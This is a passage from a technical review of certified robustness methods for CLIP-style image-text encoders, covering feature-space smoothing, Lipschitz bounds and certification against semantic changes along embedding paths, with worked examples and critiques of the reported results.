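| CLIP | Feature-space | 86.7 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 0.82 |
| CLIP | Majority vote | 86.8 | 73.3 | 53.0 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | Feature-space | 91.3 | 81.3 | 64.0 | 1.14 |
| SigLIP 2 | Majority vote | 91.3 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | Feature-space | 86.4 | 71.3 | 57.3 | 0.91 |
| EVA-CLIP | Majority vote | 86.4 | 71.0 | 54.5 | 0.83 |

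The denoiser contributes most of the booster's gain. At a radius of 0.5, CLIP's certified accuracy was 37.0% without the booster, 42.9% with the mapper alone, 61.5% with the denoiser alone and 72.6% with both.

The scores of the image embeddings alone cannot explain these results. At σ = 0.50, certifying a radius of 1.0 requires Φ⁻¹(S) to be at least 2, even with the widest possible margin. In the paper's measurements of the boosted embeddings, fewer than 10% of the images reach this for CLIP, yet the table lists 50.0% as certified. The ImageNet certificates probably use the score of the head's output vector, which training had made more stable under noise and easier to separate by class. If so, the results show that the method works well with a trained classifier, but not that a guarantee on CLIP's own embedding is enough for new prompts.

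The paper describes a lower confidence bound for the majority vote, but for S it describes only an average over 10,000 noisy copies, which doesn't account for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, would lower S by 0.019 at α = 0.001. This would reduce the cosine bound in the worked example from 0.748 to about 0.68. It would also make the threshold of 0.9984 unreachable, since even a measured S of 1 would only guarantee a true value of at least 0.981. Bounds that take the variance into account would lower S by less.

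Xia and colleagues also attacked the classifiers. With CLIP, accuracy was still 86.2% at an l2 norm of 16 under the stronger of two attacks, although the same kind of attack had pushed the cosine below 0.5 for 99.4% of the images. Both attacks were optimized to move the embedding far from its clean value, not towards another class. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifiers would resist an attacker who wants a wrong answer.

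### Retrieval with text on COCO

The zero-shot test in *Feature-Space Smoothing* is image-to-text retrieval on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions. The system has to find a matching caption for each of 5,000 images, using the text encoder's embeddings without a trained head. The table gives the percentage of images whose top caption is correct and certified at σ = 0.25.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Radius 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
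|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.1 | 45.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 |

More noise made the results worse. At σ = 0.50 and a radius of 0.125, the shares fell to 5.8% for CLIP and 13.0% for SigLIP 2. The paper doesn't report results for EVA-CLIP or ordinary smoothing on this task. The missing comparison with ordinary smoothing matters more, because the same boosted embeddings could also be used for majority voting.

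The paper attributes the weak certificates to the captions, many of which mean nearly the same thing, so the best wrong caption is often close to the right one. The paper's margin plots show most COCO images near a decision boundary, while the margins were much larger on ImageNet with the trained prototypes.

Even these weak results seem higher than the published formula would allow. With the margins of the cat example, a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 would require Φ⁻¹(S) to be about 4.95, so S would have to exceed 0.9999996. On the ImageNet test images, the boosted CLIP's scores were too low for any image to keep a cosine of 0.5 at that radius. Unless COCO images are far more stable, the 9.3% would require image embeddings at least 0.87 from every boundary, compared with 0.079 in the example. Cosines of around 0.3 between images and captions practically rule out such distances. The paper's description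 does not explain the discrepancy, and the code is promised only on publication, so the COCO radii are not yet a sound basis for comparison.

A bound on the embedding holds whichever model uses it, including models that generate text. Seferis and colleagues certify such models by sorting their answers into categories. *Feature-Space Smoothing* tests them only with attacks and does not certify the text they generate. Averaging eight noisy copies of each image, with the booster, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a ten-class task from 3.8% to 87.2% under a strong targeted attack.

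### A radius for any pair of prompts

A more direct way to get a prompt-dependent radius is to use the averaged embedding's own margin. This relies on a property of Gaussian averages that Salman and co-authors proved in 2019. Let h be any function of the image with values between 0 and 1, and let h̄(x) be its average over Gaussian noise. Then Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when x changes by δ. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 survey by Brau, Piras and colleagues, shows that applying this bound to votes gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

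The smoothed classifier here computes f̄(x) and picks the prompt with which it has the largest inner product. For a winning prompt a and a rival b, take the unit vector that points from one to the other,

u = (t_a − t_b) / ‖t_a − t_b‖,

and define h(x) = (1 + f(x) · u)/2. Since f(x) and u both have unit length, h lies between 0 and 1. Its average is

h̄(x) = (1 + m)/2, where m = f̄(x) · (t_a − t_b) / ‖t_a − t_b‖.

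The classifier prefers a to b as long as m is positive, which is the same as Φ⁻¹(h̄) being positive. A perturbation can lower Φ⁻¹(h̄) by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so a stays ahead of b for every δ with an l2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹((1 + m)/2).

With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest pairwise radius. For small m, R is about 1.25σm, the same radius Pautov and colleagues would get if they used text embeddings as prototypes and the correct boundary distance.

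Suppose the averaged embedding's inner products with the two prompts are 0.30 and 0.25, the cosines in the example. Then m = 0.079, (1 + m)/2 = 0.5395 and Φ⁻¹(0.5395) = 0.099, so the radius is 0.025 at σ = 0.25 and 0.050 at σ = 0.50. A majority vote of 95% would give radii of 0.41 and 0.82, about 17 times as large.

The formula has the same form as the radius for a vote, with (1 + m)/2 in place of p_A. We can therefore express a margin as the vote share that would give the same radius. The table lists these vote shares for two prompts with a cosine of 0.8 at σ = 0.25, ignoring sampling error.

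| Cosine with winner | Cosine with rival | m | Equivalent vote share | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.016 | 50.8% | 0.005 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.079 | 54.0% | 0.025 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.158 | 57.9% | 0.050 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.316 | 65.8% | 0.102 |

The averaged embedding has one real advantage over votes, which is that a single estimate of it covers every possible prompt. By a standard concentration inequality, the average of n unit vectors lies within

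(1 + √(2 ln(1/α))) / √n

of the true average with probability at least 1 − α, in any number of dimensions. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this distance is 0.015, so m can be wrong by at most 0.015 for every pair of prompts at once. In the example, the radius falls from 0.025 to 0.020. The user may try any number of wordings, or let an optimiser adjust the prompt vectors, without drawing fresh noise. For votes, the corresponding correction cost 19 percentage points of the vote share, compared with 0.75 points here. An averaged RN50 embedding also takes up only 4 KB at four bytes per number.

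The direct radius and the one in *Feature-Space Smoothing* are computed from different information, so neither is always larger. In the cat example, the *Feature-Space Smoothing* radius reaches 0.025 only if the noisy embeddings have an average cosine of at least 0.9977 with the clean embedding. If that average is below about 0.997, the method certifies nothing, while the direct formula still gives a small radius as long as the averaged embedding has a positive margin.

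### What the image-text gap does to certificates

CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy different regions of the sphere, so even a matching pair is far apart. The cat image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own prompt, which puts them 1.18 apart, almost twice the distance between the cat and dog prompts. Only the image embedding's component along t_a − t_b contributes to the margin between the two classes, and that component has length 0.079, while the whole embedding has length 1.

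CLIP's training does little to close this gap, because the loss compares the scores within a batch and does not require any of them to be close to 1. The released models multiply the scores by about 100, so CLIP can give one class a probability near 1 even when the embedding is only 4.5° from the boundary. The multiplication doesn't enlarge the certificate, because it increases the margin and the possible change in the margin by the same factor.

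A majority vote uses only the sign of each margin. If every noisy copy had cosines of exactly 0.30 and 0.25, the vote would be unanimous, and 100,000 copies would certify a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25. The averaged embedding would certify a radius of only 0.025. The proof for the average assumes nothing about the encoder except that its outputs have unit length, so it must cover noisy copies whose embeddings move to the opposite side of the sphere, where m is −1. If 7.3% of the copies did this, they would cancel the lead of "cat". A perturbation would have to change the votes of 45% of the copies to overturn a 95% vote.

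Real image embeddings probably never move that far, but proving it would require a bound on the network itself. A user who knows the prompts can instead remove the irrelevant directions. With two prompts, the user keeps only each noisy embedding's component along u and rescales it to length 1. Each copy then becomes +1 or −1, (1 + m)/2 becomes the share of copies classified as "cat", and the formula gives the majority-vote radius. Leaving the prompts out of the smoothing step therefore reduces the radius from 0.41 to 0.025.

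Removing irrelevant directions helps less when there are many prompts. The differences between 1,000 ImageNet prompts can span all 512 dimensions of the embedding, which leaves no irrelevant direction to remove.

The gap would affect prototypes made from images less. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.9 with its own class prototype and 0.7 with a rival, and the two prototypes have a cosine of 0.7 with each other. Then m is 0.26 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.08, more than three times the radius in the text example. But making these prototypes requires images of each class, so the classifier would no longer be zero-shot.

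### Lipschitz bounds without sampling

A certificate needs neither noise nor statistics if someone can prove a limit on how fast the encoder's output changes. A function f has the Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

A perturbation δ then changes the margin between two prompts by at most L‖δ‖‖t_a − t_b‖, so the answer stays the same for every δ with norm below m/L. The certificate takes one pass through the network, holds with certainty and applies to any prompts. The same bound applies to smoothing, because averaging makes 0.80/σ a valid value of L for f̄. At σ = 0.25, L is 3.2, so m = 0.079 again gives a radius of 0.025.

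The fastest way to bound L for an existing network is to multiply the constants of its layers. This bound is valid but far too large, because it assumes that the worst directions of all layers line up. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the bound is 2 × 2 = 4. The two layers together leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

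The error grows exponentially with depth. In CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, each of the 12 blocks has two sub-layers and adds each one's output to its input. Even if every sub-layer had a constant of 1, each addition would have a bound of 2, and the 24 additions together would have a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, which would give the cat image a radius of five billionths.

Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention sub-layers, which let each image patch weight information from the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs are unrestricted. The input determines both the weights and the values they multiply, so the output can change ever faster as the input grows. Layer normalisation, another standard component, divides by the spread of its inputs, so it can amplify changes enormously when that spread is close to zero. CLIP's convolutional encoders have the same problem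 with attention because they end with an attention layer.

### Networks built to have a known constant

The methods that Brau and colleagues survey mostly avoid this problem by training new networks whose layers each have a constant of 1. They penalise weight matrices that stretch vectors, construct matrices that cannot stretch them, or restrict each training step to such matrices. Training must also enlarge the margins, because a network with a small constant can still have tiny margins.

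A large margin alone is little evidence of robustness, as an example from the survey shows. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but moving the image a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

This work has benefited convolutional networks most. According to the survey, no transformer has been certified at comparable radii. Several groups have modified attention to give it a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues consider those designs more useful for stable training than for certification.

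An image encoder trained from the start with L = 1 would suit open vocabularies well, because it could certify predictions for any prompts with one pass per image. With the margins of the cat example, the certified radius would be 0.079. But the encoder might not keep those margins, because the constraint limits how far apart it can place two similar images. The survey describes no CLIP-type model of this kind.

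Even a deterministic certificate depends on correct code. Brau and colleagues cite an audit in which Tobler and co-authors examined the reference implementation of one such method. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common source of error is the power method, which approaches a matrix's largest stretching factor from below. Stopping it early underestimates that factor, which makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large.

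### Recent attempts on pretrained models

Zhong and Tandon (2024) combine the two approaches in *SPLITZ*. They observe that a network's early layers often have smaller Lipschitz constants than its later ones. Their method trains the first part of the network to keep its local Lipschitz constant small, adds noise to that part's output, and takes a majority vote over the second part's predictions. The certified radius is roughly the smoothing radius of the second part divided by the local Lipschitz constant of the first. At a radius of 1.0, SPLITZ certified 43.2% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 39.8% for the best earlier method.

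CLIP's vision transformers begin with a linear layer whose Lipschitz constant is easy to compute exactly, so one could split them after that layer without retraining. The remaining layers would still have to recognise noisy inputs, and the vote would again depend on the prompts.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) keep a pretrained encoder, such as one from the CLIP family, but replace the classifier. They fit a normal distribution to each class's embeddings and assign an image to the class with the highest score under these distributions. This score gives an exact formula for a safe distance in embedding space. For two classes with equal, round distributions, the formula gives the boundary distance above with the unsquared denominator. They also bound how much certified accuracy can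 fall when the embeddings only approximately follow the fitted distributions, and report competitive results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Fitting the distributions takes labelled images of each class, so the method is not zero-shot. Converting the safe distance into an image radius also requires the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change relative to a change in the input near a given image. The certificate needs a proven upper bound on this constant, because an underestimate makes it invalid. Comparing an image with sampled or attacked versions of itself gives only a lower bound.

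Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call numerical Lipschitz bounds on standard pretrained networks vacuous and certify attack detection instead. An image that a small perturbation has just pushed across a decision boundary must still be close to it, so its margin is small. Their detector rejects every image whose margin is below a threshold proportional to L and the attack size. If L is a valid Lipschitz bound, the detector catches every successful attack up to that size, but it does not guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same.

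For ordinary pretrained networks, they replace L with a local estimate, so the proof covers only some inputs. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the detectors rejected all the successful attacks they were tested on, but the formal certificate covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks. One detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images at an attack size of 0.5. Adversarial training of the classifier, which widens the margins, reduced this to 32.2%. A detector for a zero-shot classifier with many similar prompts would probably also reject many clean images, since their margins are normally small too.

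## Certifying against changes described in words

The certificates described so far cover small changes to pixel values. Many changes that matter in practice, such as a different shape, colour or background, alter pixel values greatly but are easy to describe in words. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of such natural variation, CLIP correctly classified 38.25% of a set of language-induced adversarial images. A version of CLIP built to be robust reached 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong.

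One way to certify against such changes is to produce them with an image generator. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) represents a change, such as added rain or closing eyes, as a direction in the generator's internal space. All the altered versions of a picture then lie on one line segment, which a verifier can propagate through the classifier. This requires a generator trained on suitable images and a verifier that can handle the classifier, but CLIP's encoders are too large for exact verifiers.

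Yang and colleagues avoid both requirements by working only with embeddings. Their method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses prompts to define both the classes and the change to the image. They say it is the first to certify vision-language models against semantic changes without extra data for each kind of change.

### Rotating the embedding in a plane

Take a picture of gyoza (Japanese dumplings) and suppose that a user wants to know whether CLIP would still recognise them if they were more triangular. The user writes a source prompt, "a photo of gyoza", and a target prompt, "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their text embeddings u_a and u_b span a plane through the origin. Two perpendicular unit vectors describe this plane:

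e₁ = u_a, and e₂ = (u_b − (u_b · u_a) u_a), rescaled to length 1.

The image embedding z splits into a part of length r inside the plane and a remainder z_⊥ at right angles to it. If the part inside the plane makes an angle φ₀ with e₁, then rotating it to another angle φ gives

γ(φ) = r (cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + z_⊥.

The rotation leaves r and z_⊥ unchanged, so γ(φ) still has unit length. Yang and colleagues interpret z_⊥ as everything in the picture unrelated to the two prompts.

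The path starts at φ₀, the position of the original image. It can end at the angle of the target prompt, which requires no second image, or at the angle of a reference image that shows the target attribute. Yang and colleagues call these the text-specified and image-specified settings.

### Finding where the label changes

For two classes with text embeddings u_c and u_c′, the margin along the path is

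m(φ) = γ(φ) · (u_c − u_c′) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A = r e₁ · (u_c − u_c′), B = r e₂ · (u_c − u_c′) and C = z_⊥ · (u_c − u_c′).

The label can change only where a margin is zero, because the path then crosses the flat boundary between two prompts. Writing A cos φ + B sin φ as R cos(φ − ψ), with R = √(A² + B²) and ψ the angle of the point (A, B), turns the condition m(φ) = 0 into

cos(φ − ψ) = −C/R.

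Unless A and B are both zero, this equation has at most two solutions in a full turn. Yang and colleagues solve it for every pair of classes, sort the solutions that fall on the path, and check which class wins in each interval between them. The result is exact for the unsmoothed classifier, with no noise and no error probability.

In the main example, the classifier labels the picture "gyoza" over the first 0.77 of the range and "samosa" after that. With "a soft photo of gyoza" as the target, the label changes to "dumplings" at 0.63. It does not change for "a photo of gyoza on a plate".

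The following invented values give the same result as the triangular example. The picture has a cosine of 0.30 with the source prompt, which is also the class prompt for gyoza, 0.29 with the target prompt, and 0.2763 with the prompt for samosa. The source and target prompts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and the samosa prompt has cosines of 0.8 with the source and 0.85 with the target. The path then runs from 8.7° to 25.8°, and the margin of gyoza over samosa is

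m(φ) = 0.0607 cos φ − 0.0905 sin φ − 0.0226.

Here R is 0.109 and ψ is −56.2°, so m is zero when cos(φ + 56.2°) = 0.207, which gives φ = 21.9°. This is 77% of the way along the path.

| Position on the path | Angle | Cosine with "triangular gyoza" | Cosine with "gyoza" | Cosine with "samosa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7° | 0.290 | 0.300 | 0.276 |
| 0.5 | 17.3° | 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.281 |
| 0.77 | 21.9° | 0.303 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
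| 1 | 25.8° | 0.303 | 0.273 | 0.281 |

In this example, the label changes mainly because the gyoza score falls, while the samosa score hardly rises. The gyoza score falls because the path turns away from the source prompt, which also represents the class. CLIP need not give a real photograph of triangular gyoza a lower gyoza score. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute word, to keep other changes out of the plane.

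Yang and colleagues note that attributes like size have no objective scale, so the range depends on the chosen endpoint, and 0.77 doesn't mean "77% triangular". A photograph of very triangular gyoza could lie beyond the end of a text-specified path, where the certificate does not apply.

### An allowance for misalignment

The embedding of a real photograph of triangular gyoza will not lie exactly on the path. Yang and colleagues therefore allow it to be up to a distance δ away. As in their bound for a moving image embedding, the margin between c and c′ changes by at most δ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so the label c is stable at φ if

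m(φ) > δ ‖u_c − u_c′‖

for every rival c′.

In the worked example, the prompts for gyoza and samosa are 0.632 apart. With δ = 0.02, the margin must exceed 0.0126, which it does only over the first 37% of the path. Beyond that point, a photograph within the allowance could get either label. At the start of the path, the margin is 0.0237, which is enough for a δ of at most 0.037.

Real values of δ are probably much larger. Yang and colleagues define δ as a bound on the distance between the embeddings of any matching image and text. *Mitigate the Gap* (Eslami and de Melo, 2024) reports an average cosine of about 0.22 for matching pairs under CLIP's ViT-B/32 model, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.25. The margin of a unit vector never exceeds ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so no label can satisfy the stability condition once δ reaches 1. Taken literally, the bound therefore certifies nothing for ordinary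 CLIP.

Training the encoders to reduce the gap doesn't solve this. Eslami and de Melo's AlignCLIP, which shares most of its parameters between the two encoders and pushes dissimilar images apart, raised the average cosine to between 0.62 and 0.67. Matching pairs are still at least 0.81 apart, more than 20 times what the gyoza picture can tolerate.

However, the full distance between images and texts may be the wrong measure. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap leaves the ranking of similarities mostly intact, and they treat it as a constant shift at right angles to the directions that carry meaning. Such a shift would not affect the margins. The proof of the stability condition also needs only the distance between the real photograph's embedding and the path, and both lie on the image side of the gap.

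Even that distance may be too large. The closest image that Yang and colleagues retrieved for the end of the triangular path showed a samosa and had a cosine similarity of 0.92, a distance of 0.40. It shows a different scene, so some of the distance is unrelated to shape. An image of the same dish with only its shape altered might be much closer, but someone would have to measure this.

Yang and colleagues leave measuring real misalignment to later work. Instead, they tried a range of values for δ on ImageNet images and sampled embeddings within that distance of the path. The label almost never changed where the bound certified it, as the proof requires. It also seldom changed where the bound did not certify it, which they take as evidence that the bound is conservative. But their ViT-B/16 model has 512-dimensional embeddings, and a random step of 0.40 would typically change the gyoza margin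 by only about 0.011, compared with 0.25 in the worst direction. A real change of shape moves the embedding in a specific direction, which may be towards the samosa prompt.

### The comparison with ExactLine

Yang and colleagues compare their paths with ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) introduced in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. ExactLine divides the straight line between two inputs into pieces on which the network is a linear function plus a constant. It can then find every change of label on the line, including those that testing separate points would miss. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, for example, it found a region with the advice "strong left", missed by sampling, inside a "weak left" region.

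A straight line in pixel space between two images is a cross-fade. The midpoint between an image of round gyoza and one of triangular gyoza is a double exposure of both, not gyoza of an intermediate shape. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm also requires a piecewise-linear network. ViT-B/16's attention layers are not piecewise linear, so the baseline must be an adaptation of the algorithm.

To judge which path follows a real change better, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images in which an attribute changes gradually. They fitted an arc to the embeddings of each sequence and measured the share of the arc that keeps the initial label. The discrepancy is the average absolute difference between this share and the same share on the path being tested. For instance, if the label changes 0.77 of the way along the path and 0.70 of the way along the arc, the difference is 7 percentage points.

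Multimodal language models generated the synthetic sequences, and Yang and colleagues discarded those with severe artefacts or unintended edits. The real sequences came from eight image datasets. The table lists some of the discrepancies in percentage points, where lower is better.

| Images | Attribute | ExactLine | Text-specified | Image-specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, synthetic | Texture | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
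| Flowers, synthetic | Shape | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Food, synthetic | Colour | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Cars, real | Colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Aircraft, real | Viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Aircraft, real | Background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Caltech101 (objects), real | Style | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| Food, real | Shape | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Caltech101 (objects), real | Viewpoint | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

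The image-specified version did better than ExactLine in every comparison except two, where they tied at zero. This is the fairer test, since both methods receive the last image of the sequence. The text-specified version, which needs only words, usually did better than ExactLine too, but it was slightly worse for the colour of synthetic food, the background of aircraft and the style of Caltech101 objects. For the viewpoint of aircraft, both versions were off by more than a quarter of the range on average.

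A discrepancy of zero may be weak evidence of accuracy. If the label never changes on either the arc or the tested path, both shares are 100% and the difference is zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such cases test only whether a method predicts changes that do not occur. Most of the zeros probably arose this way, because two paths that cross a boundary would rarely cross it at exactly the same point for every image. A rule that always predicted "no change" would also score zero on these sequences. Yang and colleagues do not report how such a rule would do on the other sequences, so it is hard to judge how well their method locates the changes.

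The measure also doesn't depend on which label replaces the first one. If the label changes to "samosa" along the arc and to "dumplings" at the same point along the tested path, the discrepancy is zero.

The real sequences may favour the method as well. Yang and colleagues grouped the images of each class by their CLIP embeddings, ranked the groups by similarity to the attribute prompts, and then picked representative images by hand. These sequences therefore depend partly on the same image-prompt similarity that the method assumes. The synthetic sequences avoid this ranking, so they are better evidence, although each dataset contributed only three classes.

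### From the path to real photographs

The proof concerns a curve in embedding space. Nothing guarantees that any photograph has an embedding on that curve, or that making real gyoza more triangular would move the embedding along it. Yang and colleagues test this assumption in several ways, but the results support it only in part.

In one test, images from pairs of classes were sorted along a single direction in embedding space, and the share of the second class rose steadily along it. This suggests that CLIP arranges images by attributes such as texture. However, the direction was computed from the average image embeddings of the two classes, so the test doesn't show that text prompts would give the same direction.

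Another test measured how much rewording a prompt moves its text embedding. Synonyms for the attribute and changes of template left the embeddings very similar, while different names for a class, such as "goldfish" and "Carassius cuvieri", moved them further. But even a small move can turn the plane considerably. In the worked example, suppose a synonym for "triangular" moves the target embedding by 0.2 at right angles to the plane, which leaves its cosine with the old embedding at about 0.98. The direction e₂ then turns by about 25°, and the label may change at a different point or not at all.

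Yang and colleagues say their framework depends on how well the prompts describe the change and how well the image and text embeddings align, and that the bound can become conservative when the gap is large. They also warn that real sequences can contain unintended changes and that synthetic ones can contain artefacts. They intend the certificates to complement testing for a particular application, and caution against reading them as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or safety-critical use. Andrew Cullen, one of Yang's colleagues on the paper, had already argued in *Position* (2025), written with other co-authors, that the way certificates are presented and perceived does not match what they can do.

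A classifier's label should sometimes change. When Yang and colleagues applied the target "round" to a picture of a samosa, the label changed to "gyoza". If a food's shape determines what it is, the label should change at some point. They suggest choosing prompts that give longer intervals of constant prediction, but this could also reward a classifier for missing a real difference.

### Pixel attacks and new class prompts

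The intervals do not protect against adversarial perturbations, because the certificate covers only one curve and an attacker can push the image embedding in any direction, including straight towards the nearest boundary. The allowance δ could in principle cover some pixel changes, but the provable bounds on how far such changes move CLIP's embeddings are too loose to be useful.

The intervals also hold only for the set of class prompts used to compute them. A user who adds "wonton" or rewords a class prompt has to compute them again, even if the picture and the description of the change stay the same.

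This takes little computation because the image embedding can be reused. With 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 pairs, each with its own equation of the form above. A user who only wants to know where the current label first changes needs 999 of these equations, one for each other class.
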